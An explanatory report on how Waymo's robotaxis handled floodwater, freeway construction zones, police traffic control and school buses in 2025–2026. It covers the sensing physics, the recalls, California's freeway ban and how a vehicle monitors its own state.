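A pulse may bounce off the water, hit a parked van and return the same way. The software calculates positions as if the light had travelled in a straight line, so it places the van below the road, where its mirror image would be. These false points can look like noise or a pit. They can also help reveal water, since dry asphalt rarely produces them. Ripples and mud make water easier to detect because both send more light back to the sensor.

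Most of the light a camera receives from water is a reflection of something else. A flooded street can look like bright sky, upside-down shopfronts or, under cloud, plain grey tarmac, and its appearance changes as the car approaches. Stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing two views, place a reflected lamp post as far below the surface as the real one stands above it. At night, the water reflects the headlight beams forward, away from the car, so the surface can look black.

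Even if the software outlines the water perfectly, the surface hides the road beneath, so water a centimetre deep can look the same from in front as water a metre deep in an underpass. The best clues to depth are objects of known size that stick out of the water, such as kerbs, tyres and door sills.

Researchers have tried to use the reflections to detect water. Light that bounces off water tends to become polarised, so its waves vibrate mostly in one direction. Nguyen, Milford and Mahony (2017), in *3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras*, put polarising filters on a pair of cameras and looked for differences in brightness and colour. Their system detected water more than 100 metres away, which would be ample for a car in a city, but the test covered only about two kilometres of driving, on and off road.

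*Single Image Water Hazard Detection using FCN with Reflection Attention Units* (2018) describes a network that detects water in a single camera image. It compares each patch of ground with the parts of the image above it, where the reflected object should be. Han, Nguyen and colleagues collected 11,455 stereo images and labelled 985 of them. The comparison improved both precision and recall (the share of real water that the network finds) over standard segmentation networks. They studied puddles, though, and a network that finds puddles well may still be unable to identify the dangerous ones.

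Neither study measured depth. *Water level prediction from social media images with a multi-task ranking approach* (Chaudhary et al., 2020) estimates it from ordinary photographs. The paper introduces a set of 8,145 flood images, and its model's typical error was about 11 cm. People and vehicles standing in the water give such photographs a scale, which a robotaxi's camera images may lack on an empty road at night.

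### How much water a car can take

FEMA, the US emergency management agency, warns that six inches of water (15 cm) reaches the bottom of most passenger cars and can make them stall or lose control. A foot (30 cm) will float many vehicles. The National Weather Service says a foot of rushing water is enough to carry away most cars, and two feet (61 cm) can carry away SUVs and trucks.

These figures roughly match a simple calculation. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about 8 square metres, so each 10 cm of water above its underside holds up about 800 kg, as long as no water gets in. A two-tonne car with 15 cm of ground clearance would lift off at about 40 cm. Its tyres would lose most of their grip before that, because little weight would be pressing them onto the road.

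A current greatly lowers the limit. In full-size tests in 2017, engineers at the University of New South Wales found that water 15 cm deep, moving at one metre per second, could shift a Toyota Yaris weighing just over a tonne. A 2.5-tonne Nissan Patrol became unstable at 45 cm in a similar current. The push grows with the square of the water's speed, so doubling the speed roughly quadruples the push at the same depth.

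### Using a dry map to measure a flood

A robotaxi can't see the bottom, but it may have a map of the road's height from when it was dry. Still water has a level surface, so if the car can work out the height of the water at its edge, it knows the height everywhere. The greatest depth is then

d = h(edge) − h(lowest point)

Suppose the water's edge meets the mapped road at an elevation of 102.40 m, and the lowest mapped point in the dip ahead is at 101.95 m. The water there is 102.40 − 101.95 = 0.45 m deep.

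Neither height is exact. If each has a typical error of 5 cm and the errors are independent, they combine to

√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7 cm

The estimate is therefore 45 cm, give or take 7 cm. Even if it is too high by twice that error, the water is 31 cm deep, about the depth at which FEMA expects many vehicles to float. The method is much less helpful in shallow water. If the edge had been at 102.10 m, the estimate would be 15 cm, and with the same 14 cm margin the depth could be anywhere from 1 cm, a harmless puddle, to 29 cm, nearly a foot.

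An error that raises or lowers the whole map equally doesn't affect the depth estimate, which depends only on the difference between the two heights. Finding the water's edge is harder, and mistaking water for wet asphalt there makes the flood seem shallower than it is, which is more dangerous than overestimating its depth. On a ramp that drops 5 cm per metre, missing the first four metres of water would put the edge 20 cm too low and make the depth estimate 20 cm too small.

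The method gives the wrong depth if the road under the water no longer matches the map. If the flood has washed away 30 cm of roadway, the water in the example is 75 cm deep, but the calculation still gives 45 cm. A map made before roadworks can cause the same error on a smaller scale. Shallow-looking water can also hide stalled vehicles and fast currents, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*.

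The surface of moving water may not be level, so its height at one edge may be wrong for the middle. Comparing the near and far edges would catch some of these errors, since both should be at the same height if the water is still and the map is correct. But the far edge may be 50 metres away, where the lidar gets the least light back, and equal heights don't rule out a flow across the road. A current may also sweep a car away at a depth it could cross in still water, and the water may rise while the car is deciding whether to cross.

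### San Antonio: the car had detected the water

On the night of 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, and the current pulled it off the road and into Salado Creek. Recovering the car took most of a day, according to GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. Waymo kept its service in the city closed while it reviewed how it monitors floods.

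The car saw the water, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On a road with a 40 mph limit, it "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo uses "untraversable" to describe a flooded section that a vehicle cannot safely cross.

The first two of the five steps worked well enough. The sensors registered the water, and the software recognised it as a possible danger. The failure was either in judging whether the car could cope or in the response. The report's wording suggests the response was at fault, since it describes the defect as a car that "may slow but not stop" on higher-speed roads after detecting such a lane. However, the field for the cause is blank. The software may have underestimated the depth, or it may have had a good estimate but followed a rule that let the car continue when the danger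 was only possible.

Speed probably made the problem worse. A car travelling at 40 mph needs about 53 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, a rate comfortable for passengers. At that distance, still water reflects nearly four-fifths of a lidar pulse away from the sensor. This could explain why the recall concerns higher-speed roads, although the report gives no reason.

The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* states the cause more firmly, attributing the accident to a decision system with no "hard-stop condition" for water in its path. That explanation would fit what happened, but it is not in the recall report.

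Extra sensors or more training images of floods would have made little difference for this car, because it had already detected the water. A stricter rule about when to stop might have saved it. A remote assistant might also have saved it, if the software had stopped the car and requested help.

GovTech reports that high water had caught another Waymo in San Antonio about two weeks earlier, and that cars with passengers had got stuck in Phoenix during a storm the previous September. The recall report's chronology begins on 20 April and includes neither.

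### A remedy made of weather limits and map changes

Waymo's Safety Board decided on 24 April to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, because every car capable of driverless operation ran an affected version of the ADS.

By then the company had applied an interim remedy to the whole fleet, on the day of the accident. The remedy narrowed the approved scope of operation, in effect the ODD (the conditions in which the ADS may drive), to exclude more of the situations with a raised risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. The company did this by adding weather-related limits on when and where cars could run and by changing their maps. In a statement carried by TTNews, which also published *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Waymo said it was refining its operations in extreme weather. It also told reporters that it was limiting access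 to higher-speed roads where flash flooding might occur.

These measures make a car less likely to reach a flood. Nothing in the report indicates that they change what the car does when it gets there. If the forecast and the map both fail, a car with the interim remedy may still slow down and then drive into the water.

It is unclear whether Waymo has filed a final remedy. The recall report of 6 May states only that the company was developing one. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not described the remedy and required an amended report. Ten days later, Waymo was still working on further software updates, according to TTNews. News reports on the November floods in San Francisco do not mention a completed fix. The field for remedy type is empty in the flood report, whereas the papers for Waymo's later recall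 over construction zones list it as "Software" (NHTSA, 2026).

### Atlanta: the flood came before the alert

Storms flooded parts of Atlanta on 20 May, a month after the interim remedy took effect. One empty Waymo drove into a flooded street and got stuck. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) described footage of a car standing in water almost up to its headlights. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that only one vehicle had needed recovery and that the storm had held up "a handful" of others for a while.

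One of the newspaper's videographers, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in a Waymo that day. Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times. First, while pulling over for safety, it entered a flooded church car park, and a customer service agent had to reverse it. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed, jerked, stopped for five to ten minutes and then got out on its own. The third time, under a bridge near Mechanicsville, cars in the left lane were getting through easily, but the Waymo took the right lane, which had more water, and an agent had to reverse it again.

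These look like three different failures. In the car park, the car drove into the water while trying to stop safely, so it had apparently not checked its stopping place well enough. Near the college, it did not slow down as the San Antonio car had, which suggests that it either failed to detect the water or classified it as harmless. Under the bridge, it chose the worse of two lanes, although the traffic on the left was good evidence of which lane was passable.

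Knudsen was surprised that the car could not sense the water ahead. That may be what happened at the second stop, but a passenger can't tell whether the software missed the water or detected it and kept driving, as it had in San Antonio. Waymo has not published an analysis of the ride.

Waymo's general explanation was that the storm was fast and nobody had predicted it. The flooding began before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory. Waymo added that these alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring. This is a reasonable explanation of why the cars were on the road, but not of why they drove into the water.

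The Next Web concluded that Waymo's software patch had not worked, and the result supports that. But the interim remedy was closer to a set of road closures than to a change in how the cars drive, which is what "patch" suggests. Closures based on weather help only if somebody expects the weather. These closures also applied to higher-speed roads, a term the recall report doesn't define beyond its 40 mph example but which clearly doesn't cover a church car park.

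Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston; San Antonio had been shut since April. The Texas closures came as forecasters warned of more severe storms over the holiday weekend, according to AP's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas*. Waymo also paused service in Nashville within a week. The Miami Herald reported that service had resumed in some of the cities by 27 May.

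### San Francisco: a smaller fleet still got stuck

On 18 November, Waymo had the warning it had lacked in Atlanta. The company said it had tracked the approaching storm for hours and scaled back operations, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

It was not enough. At about 10:20 that morning, water was spouting from manholes at Oak and Cole streets and had flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the only passable lanes. Julia Daniel, who filmed it, said the car was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Other Waymos had apparently stalled on the same street. The Machine Record's incident register, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), lists another disabled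 car at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street.

Meanwhile, a passenger named Edward Frazer was trying to get from North Beach to Mission Bay. After an hour and a half, he posted that his car had pulled over more than ten times and that he could no longer connect to support. Frazer had taken about 500 Waymo rides and called this one by far the worst.

Waymo paused service across the Bay Area around 11 a.m., about 40 minutes after Daniel and Frazer filmed their videos. Service was still paused at 3 p.m.

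The cars on Oak Street and in Frazer's video seem to have detected water and stopped, which the San Antonio car failed to do. It is hard to tell whether the stop on Oak Street was a false alarm. Daniel's description suggests that a car could have got through, but water forcing its way up through a manhole can lift the cover and leave an open hole beneath the surface, so a careful human driver might have waited too. Blocking the lane is harder to defend, because although the car stayed out of the water, it held up everyone who could have used the shallowest way past.

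On Frazer's trip, the car stopped out of caution on street after street. Each stop may have been sensible, but together they left the passenger in a flooding city for 90 minutes, and the car never determined that the trip should end.

The smaller fleet probably reduced the number of stranded cars, but each car still driving had to deal with the water using its own sensors and rules. If Waymo doubted that the cars could do this, it should have paused the whole fleet before the streets flooded.

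### What forecasts can and cannot do

Five days later, at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, Waymo did pause its Bay Area service ahead of a week of forecast storms and very high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). City officials had already asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

The company had paused in San Francisco once before on an official flood warning. That was on Christmas Day 2025, according to Small (2025), in *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*. Waymo told a local station that the "critical severity" of the warning was the reason, as KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reported. So its practice has varied a good deal:

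| Pause | Prompted by | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 25 December 2025 | Flash flood warning | After the official warning |
| San Antonio, April 2026 | Car swept into a creek | After the accident |
| Atlanta, May 2026 | Storm with no prior flood alert | After cars got stuck |
| Dallas, Houston and Austin, May 2026 | Atlanta flood and forecast storms | Ahead of further storms |
| Bay Area, 18 November 2026 | Storm that Waymo was tracking | After cars got stuck |
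| Bay Area, 23 November 2026 | Storm and tide forecasts | Before the storm |

An early pause works best for floods that can be predicted well ahead. Astronomers can calculate the highest tides years in advance, and forecasters can follow a large winter storm for days. But a cloudburst over one part of Atlanta may come with only minutes of warning, and officials can issue an alert only after somebody has spotted the danger.

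Weather data gives no warning of a burst water main. Researchers at Utah State University estimated in 2023 that mains in the United States and Canada break about 260,000 times a year. Most of these breaks probably leave only a wet street, but a large one can flood an underpass on a dry day, in a place that no flood map marks. The escaping water can also wash away the ground under the road, and a depth estimate from the map is then at its least accurate.

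AJC asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood from a broken water main, but the company did not answer. The first car to reach the water has only its own sensors and its own rule for stopping. The interim remedy, as Waymo described it, focused on avoiding flood-prone places and weather.

San Antonio had no Waymo service for more than a week after a single accident. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, told TTNews that a pause was the responsible choice in the short term, but that in the long term "you can’t have a robotaxi service that can’t function in inclement weather". Smith expects Waymo to need a lot more data from such conditions, which probably means driving in them with people at the wheel or supervising.

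More training will not give a Jaguar robotaxi more grip in half a metre of moving water, so it cannot cross every flood. The service needs cars that can work in heavy rain and turn round at a flooded dip, even if nobody predicted the flood.

### How people do in floods

Human drivers have a poor record with floodwater. According to the National Weather Service, more than half of all flood drownings in the United States happen when someone drives into hazardous floodwater. People still do this despite the agency's "Turn Around Don't Drown" campaign, which has run since the early 2000s. In June 2025, ten months before the Waymo accident, flash floods in San Antonio killed 13 people, most of them after water swept cars off a road and into a creek. On the morning when Waymos blocked Oak Street, San Francisco firefighters rescued two people stuck in their cars at another flooded junction.

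Human drivers make the same mistake as the San Antonio car. They see the water, slow down and drive on, because the road is familiar, the car ahead got across, or turning round would take too long. They can't measure the depth either. A robotaxi with a good map and a strict rule for stopping could plausibly do better, and it would not drive on to save time.

So far, nobody has reported an injury from Waymo's flood incidents. This is partly luck, since the car that went into Salado Creek was empty, but some of those that got stuck in Phoenix and Atlanta were carrying passengers. Serious accidents have also been few partly because the fleet is small and Waymo takes its cars off the road in some of the worst weather, while people keep driving to reach work or fetch their children.

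When a robotaxi's rule for water is wrong, every car running that software has the same wrong rule at once, though one good update can correct them all. Human drivers decide separately whether to enter a flooded crossing, although one person's bad decision may lead others to follow. Judging which is safer would require knowing how often each meets a flooded road and how often it drives in. Waymo could count this from its own logs, but nobody has the figure for people, because a driver who turns round at the water's edge leaves no record.

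## Closed lanes, construction zones and police directions

A closed freeway lane is usually dry, smooth and empty. A car that checks only whether the surface ahead is drivable will detect no problem, and may steer into the closed lane to avoid the crowded one beside it. The danger is further along, where people are working on foot because they expect no traffic. To stay out of the lane, the ADS has to detect that its map and the usual rules of the road no longer apply.

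If an autonomous vehicle misses a lane closure and drives in, it has to notice that it is in a closed lane. The evidence is stronger by then, with cones on one side, machinery on the other and no other traffic in the lane. But getting out is harder, because a car that stops may block works vehicles, and one that swerves back between the cones may end up in front of traffic doing 65 mph.

### Cones, signs, flares and gestures

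In an information request to Waymo, NHTSA defined traffic control devices to include signs, signals, road markings, "channelization devices" and other devices that use colours, shapes, symbols, words or sounds. Channelization devices are cones, drums and similar objects that mark out a path.

Software can recognise a single cone fairly easily, but it must also recognise that a line of cones closes a lane. US federal guidance allows the spacing between cones along a closed lane, in feet, to be up to twice the speed limit in miles per hour. At 65 mph that is 130 feet, or about 40 metres, enough room for eight cars nose to tail. Unless the software treats the line of cones as a barrier, it will treat each gap as open road.

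To interpret a ramp closure sign, the software has to read the words, work out which ramp they refer to, and judge whether the sign is current, because crews sometimes leave signs up after the work ends. Flares are small bright points that soon burn out and can look like tail lights. An empty lane beside a full one suggests a closure, but late at night every lane may be empty. Police officers' gestures vary, and a raised palm may be meant for the driver in the next lane.

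The cues can also conflict. A traffic light may be green while an officer holds up a hand, in which case the driver must obey the officer. Painted lane lines may lead into a row of cones. When a works lorry drives through a gap in the cones, a car that copies the vehicle ahead will follow it in.

Software can handle this by adding up weak evidence. If the cues are independent, the odds of a closure are

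odds(after) = odds(before) × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

where each L is how many times likelier a cue is on a closed road than on an open one. Suppose one ramp in 1,000 is closed on a given night, so the odds start at 1 to 999. An empty ramp might be 5 times likelier if the ramp is closed, a cone at its edge 8 times, and a half-legible sign 50 times. Together they raise the odds to about 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. The sign alone would raise it only to about 5%, so a system that tested each cue separately could easily drive on.

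### Thirteen entries in Phoenix and the Bay Area

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* quotes the company's co-CEO, Dmitri Dolgov, describing freeway driving without a human backup as "very easy to learn, but very hard to master".

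Five months later, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. This is Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). All of these closures had been planned in advance, so Waymo could in principle have mapped them. Its Field Safety Committee began reviewing the entries on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had better ways to learn of closures and respond to them.

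On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones separating a closed freeway lane from the open one and entered lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* reports that the cars drove past flashing lights and other warnings, and that one rider expected to die.

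The cars hit nothing and injured nobody, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all of which had the company's fifth-generation ADS and could use freeways without a driver. In June, Waymo told Engadget that it had identified "an area of improvement" and had voluntarily restricted freeway service (*Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*).

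Twelve of the thirteen entries happened on two days. Rerouting the fleet after one car meets a closure works only if that car recognises it. Otherwise, the next car may take the same route. The recall report doesn't state whether the cars on each day entered the same zone.

### Failing to recognise the zone, or ranking it too low

Waymo attributed the defect to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise a zone is a perception problem, but the software may also have identified the closure correctly and still entered it to avoid something else, which is a planning problem. For Phoenix, Waymo mentioned only the failure to recognise the signs. For the Bay Area, it gave both causes but did not say how many of the seven cars each one explains or what the other hazards were.

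The two causes can be hard to tell apart. Many planners compare possible paths by their expected cost. Suppose there is debris in the open lane, and braking hard behind it has a cost of 8. Moving into the coned-off lane has a cost of 20 if that lane is closed, and the software puts the chance of that at 30%. The expected cost of moving over is

0.3 × 20 = 6

so the car moves over. Better recognition could raise the 30% to 90%, and a higher priority for closures could raise the cost from 20 to 60. Either change brings the expected cost to 18 and keeps the car out. The figures are invented, and Waymo has not published how its planner weighs such choices, but they show how "and/or" could be an accurate description of a single entry.

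### What the June remedy changed

The first version of the report on file with NHTSA, dated 17 June, only outlines the remedy. The amended version of 2 July lists its six parts. Three should keep a car out of a construction zone, and the other three apply when it may be inside one.

| Part of the remedy | When it helps |
|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | Before entry |
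| More appropriate priority for construction zones over other freeway hazards | Before entry |
| Operational changes to identify planned zones and keep cars out of them | Before entry |
| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone | After entry |
| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a zone | After entry |
| More remote assistance for a car that has entered a zone | After entry |

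Slowing down is the clearest example of self-monitoring here, because it guards against failures in the other checks. It could help a great deal, since a car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 60 metres to stop from 65 mph but only about 9 metres from 25 mph, excluding reaction time. The car also needs to slow when a construction zone is only possible, because if it waited for certainty, it could already be among the workers. But a false alarm would make a robotaxi slow down for no reason in fast traffic, where a following driver may not expect it. Slowing also doesn't get the car out of the zone, and the report doesn't explain what the car should do next.

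The part on emergency vehicles may have come from an incident in May. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a robotaxi carrying a couple in San Francisco sped through a freeway construction zone while police chased it.

Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June. The report that only outlines this software is dated 17 June, but Waymo probably wrote it before the installation began, because NHTSA's acknowledgement letter gives the report's date as 12 June. Waymo began to resume freeway service on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June.

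### The entries resumed in October

The next incidents in Waymo's filings began on 1 October, more than three months after freeway service resumed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November in Waymo's report for recall 26E086, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries.

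The company updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", as Wilkins quotes the report. That wording suggests the update was meant to keep cars away from closures, much like the interim remedy for floods. Three days after the update, three cars entered lanes that crews had marked with cones.

The California DMV also cited three cars that entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates this to 5 November. If this was a separate event from the one on 9 November, the Burlingame cars are among the eight counted up to 6 November. If the two are the same event, the recall report's date is more reliable because Waymo has the logs. Either way, the filing lists eleven entries.

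### The traffic break on Interstate 280

On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. The aim is usually to open a gap in traffic so that crews can remove debris or clear a crash (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*).

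A Waymo tried to overtake and, according to Rivers, briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down. The video spread widely before the state took any public action.

This was a hard case for an ADS because the only cue was the movement of the patrol cars. There were no cones or closure signs to detect, the map was correct and the lane lines still applied. A planner that treats a slow, weaving vehicle as an obstacle will look for a way round it. Hogan was also confused when first encountering a traffic break, but slowed down and stayed behind the police.

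The June remedy may not have covered this situation. According to Waymo's report, it improves the car's response to emergency vehicles only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, but a traffic break can happen on an ordinary stretch of freeway.

### California's ban and Waymo's response

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November by adding a restriction to the company's deployment permit, and announced the decision on 17 November. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the department called Waymo's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones where there were workers, vehicles and equipment. It cited the Burlingame closure and the traffic break, and said the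 cars had entered the closure "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions implemented following similar incidents".

To return to freeways, Waymo must give the DMV enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Potter reports that the DMV has set no timetable.

Waymo replied that safety was "at the foundation of everything we do" and that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It said it was working with the state to resume freeway service. By 17 November, Waymo had also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets to evaluate its performance. Freeway rides had been available in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Service continues on surface streets, and Waymo is still testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

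The company also told reporters that these were "largely isolated incidents". It often cites its overall safety record, which it says includes 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. That figure matters a great deal for judging robotaxis in general, but it is little help in judging how they handle closed lanes, because a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count.

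Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November and announced them on 20 November. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), recall 26E086 covers cars that may, in unusual circumstances, enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. The other recall concerns manual traffic control, in which police or other emergency staff direct vehicles through junctions by hand.

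Rivers interprets each recall as covering all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet, with both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway* gives a lower figure of 3,871, which matches the June recall and is probably left over from it. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

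### An officer hidden from view

The manual traffic control recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as cars failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, so this car had probably recognized the signal, then moved off when it could no longer detect the officer. Waymo completed a software update for this on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

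Human drivers know that an order to stop still applies when a bus passes between them and the officer. Software that uses only the current sensor data loses the order as soon as the officer is out of sight. To prevent this, the software has to store the order and have a rule for when it expires. The car drives into cross traffic if the order expires too early, and blocks the junction after the officer has walked away if it expires too late. Waymo has not disclosed what rule it now uses.

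### School buses: stopping, then driving on

Waymo's cars had shown the same behaviour a year earlier. American drivers must stop for a school bus and wait while its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 mph for such a bus and then drove on too soon. Waymo identified this as the first known case in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It is probably the Atlanta incident that led NHTSA to open an investigation that October, since Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* gives the same date for that incident.

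According to the report, Waymo designs its ADS to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off to clear the way because the system determined that the car might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle.

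Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo installed a repair that made staying stopped for a school bus take priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. It said the sensors and the ability to avoid pedestrians had kept working while the cars passed the buses.

Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". But the Austin school district reported that five of the 19 incidents it had documented happened after Waymo told it about the software updates. The district asked the company to stop driving around schools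 during pickup and drop-off.

NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026 to check whether Waymo's software fix worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025.

This is strong evidence that the repair was incomplete, but weaker evidence that it had no effect. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo replaced it, and the period since then includes roughly four times as many school days. If the rate of incidents had stayed the same, about four-fifths of them would have happened after the repair even with no growth in the fleet, so a bare majority after the repair would be an improvement. NHTSA can calculate the rate if Waymo reports how many times its cars met a stopped school bus.

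### Separate defects or one general weakness

Waymo treats these failures as separate defects, and Wilkins quotes the company describing the November recalls as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". This view has some merit, because no single repair would obviously have fixed all the failures. Waymo traced the school bus problem to one software release. The Phoenix cars drove past signs, the Bay Area cars drove between cones, and the car at the junction lost sight of an officer.

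If the defects are separate, though, each repair should last. Cars entered closed freeway lanes again within about three months of the June remedy, and they kept passing school buses after the November 2025 update. New software may sometimes undo an old repair, as happened when the August 2025 release disrupted a feature that had worked before, but repeated damage of this kind would be a general weakness in how Waymo tests its releases. The repeated failures may also reflect a larger fleet encountering more roadworks, but Waymo has not published the rates that would support this explanation.

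Hogan argues that the cases share a cause. On this view, driving is partly social behaviour, and robotaxis struggle when people replace the normal rules with improvised ones. Some of the evidence fits, but failing to notice the change is only part of the problem:

| Case | Had the car detected the exception? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | Yes | Slowed or stopped, then drove on |
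| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | No | Drove past the closure signs |
| Bay Area lanes, May 2026 | Unclear | Drove between the cones, in some cases perhaps to avoid another hazard |
| Officer at a junction, 2026 | Yes | Apparently moved off when the officer was hidden |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | Unclear | Tried to overtake the patrol cars |

The Phoenix case is the only one that Waymo blamed solely on a failure to notice. In the school bus and junction cases, the car responded to the temporary rule and then stopped following it. The San Antonio car likewise detected floodwater and slowed, but then drove on. These cases suggest that the cars have trouble continuing to follow an exceptional rule when it conflicts with an ordinary aim, such as making progress or clearing the way for a bus, a problem that better detection of cones would not correct.

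This explanation is plausible, but it is vague enough to fit almost any failure after the fact. A fairer test is whether the cars fail on a kind of exception that Waymo has not yet fixed. The car failed at the traffic break, which was one such exception, but that is a single incident, and nobody outside the company knows how many traffic breaks its cars have handled correctly.

A shared weakness seems more likely than a run of unrelated defects, mainly because the same failures came back after specific repairs. The DMV's conditions already allow for this, since they cover emergency vehicles and other road situations as well as construction zones. Fixing the problem with closed lanes alone would therefore not be enough to reopen California's freeways to Waymo.

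## Noticing that the vehicle is stuck, damaged or has hit someone

A robotaxi can recognise every cone and police officer around it and still not detect that it has been standing in the same place for ten minutes. The ADS has to monitor the vehicle as well as the road to detect that it is stuck, that a computer has failed or that a person is trapped under the bumper. Much of the evidence comes from simple sensors that ordinary cars also carry, such as accelerometers and a speed sensor on each wheel, but their readings are hard to interpret.

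### Signals from the vehicle itself

Every sign of trouble in the table below also has a harmless explanation, so the ADS usually needs more than one.

| Signal | Sign of trouble | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed against measured motion | The wheels turn faster than the car moves | A moment of slip on gravel or wet paint |
| Motor effort | The motor pushes and the car stays still | A steep hill |
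| Progress along the route | The remaining distance stops falling | A queue or a detour |
| Repeated loops | The car keeps passing the same point in the same direction | A search for a place to stop |
| Blocked sensors | One patch of the image stays blurred while the scene moves | Water that will soon run off the lens |
| Age of data | The newest reading is older than the limit | A brief delay in the car's network |
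| Contact | A jolt or a bang | A pothole |
| Tilt | The car leans more than the mapped road does | A wheel on the kerb |

Engineers express the gap between wheel speed and real motion as slip:

s = (v(wheel) − v(car)) / v(wheel)

If the wheels turn at 20 mph while the car moves at 5 mph, the slip is 0.75. The car has to measure its actual speed without relying on the wheels, for example by using satellite positioning or comparing successive lidar scans. A car carried away by a current, like the one in San Antonio, could move a lot while its wheels barely turn.

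Motor effort needs a similar comparison. Ignoring friction, the acceleration a car should have is

a = F/m − g · sin θ

where F is the push at the tyres, m the car's mass, g the pull of gravity and θ the slope. On a level road, a push of 2,000 newtons should accelerate a two-tonne car at 1 metre per second squared. If the car doesn't move, something is probably holding it. On a 10% slope, though, gravity cancels nearly all of that push, so a healthy car would barely move either. The tilt reading is therefore necessary to interpret the motor reading.

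### Watchdog timers and health checks

All these comparisons depend on a working computer. A watchdog timer checks that the computer is still running. It is separate hardware that counts down, perhaps from a tenth of a second, and the main program has to reset the count before it reaches zero. If the program freezes, the count runs out and the watchdog restarts the computer or switches to a backup. Some watchdogs also treat a reset that comes too early as a fault, because a program stuck in a short loop may do nothing except send resets. Others give the program a small calculation and check the answer.

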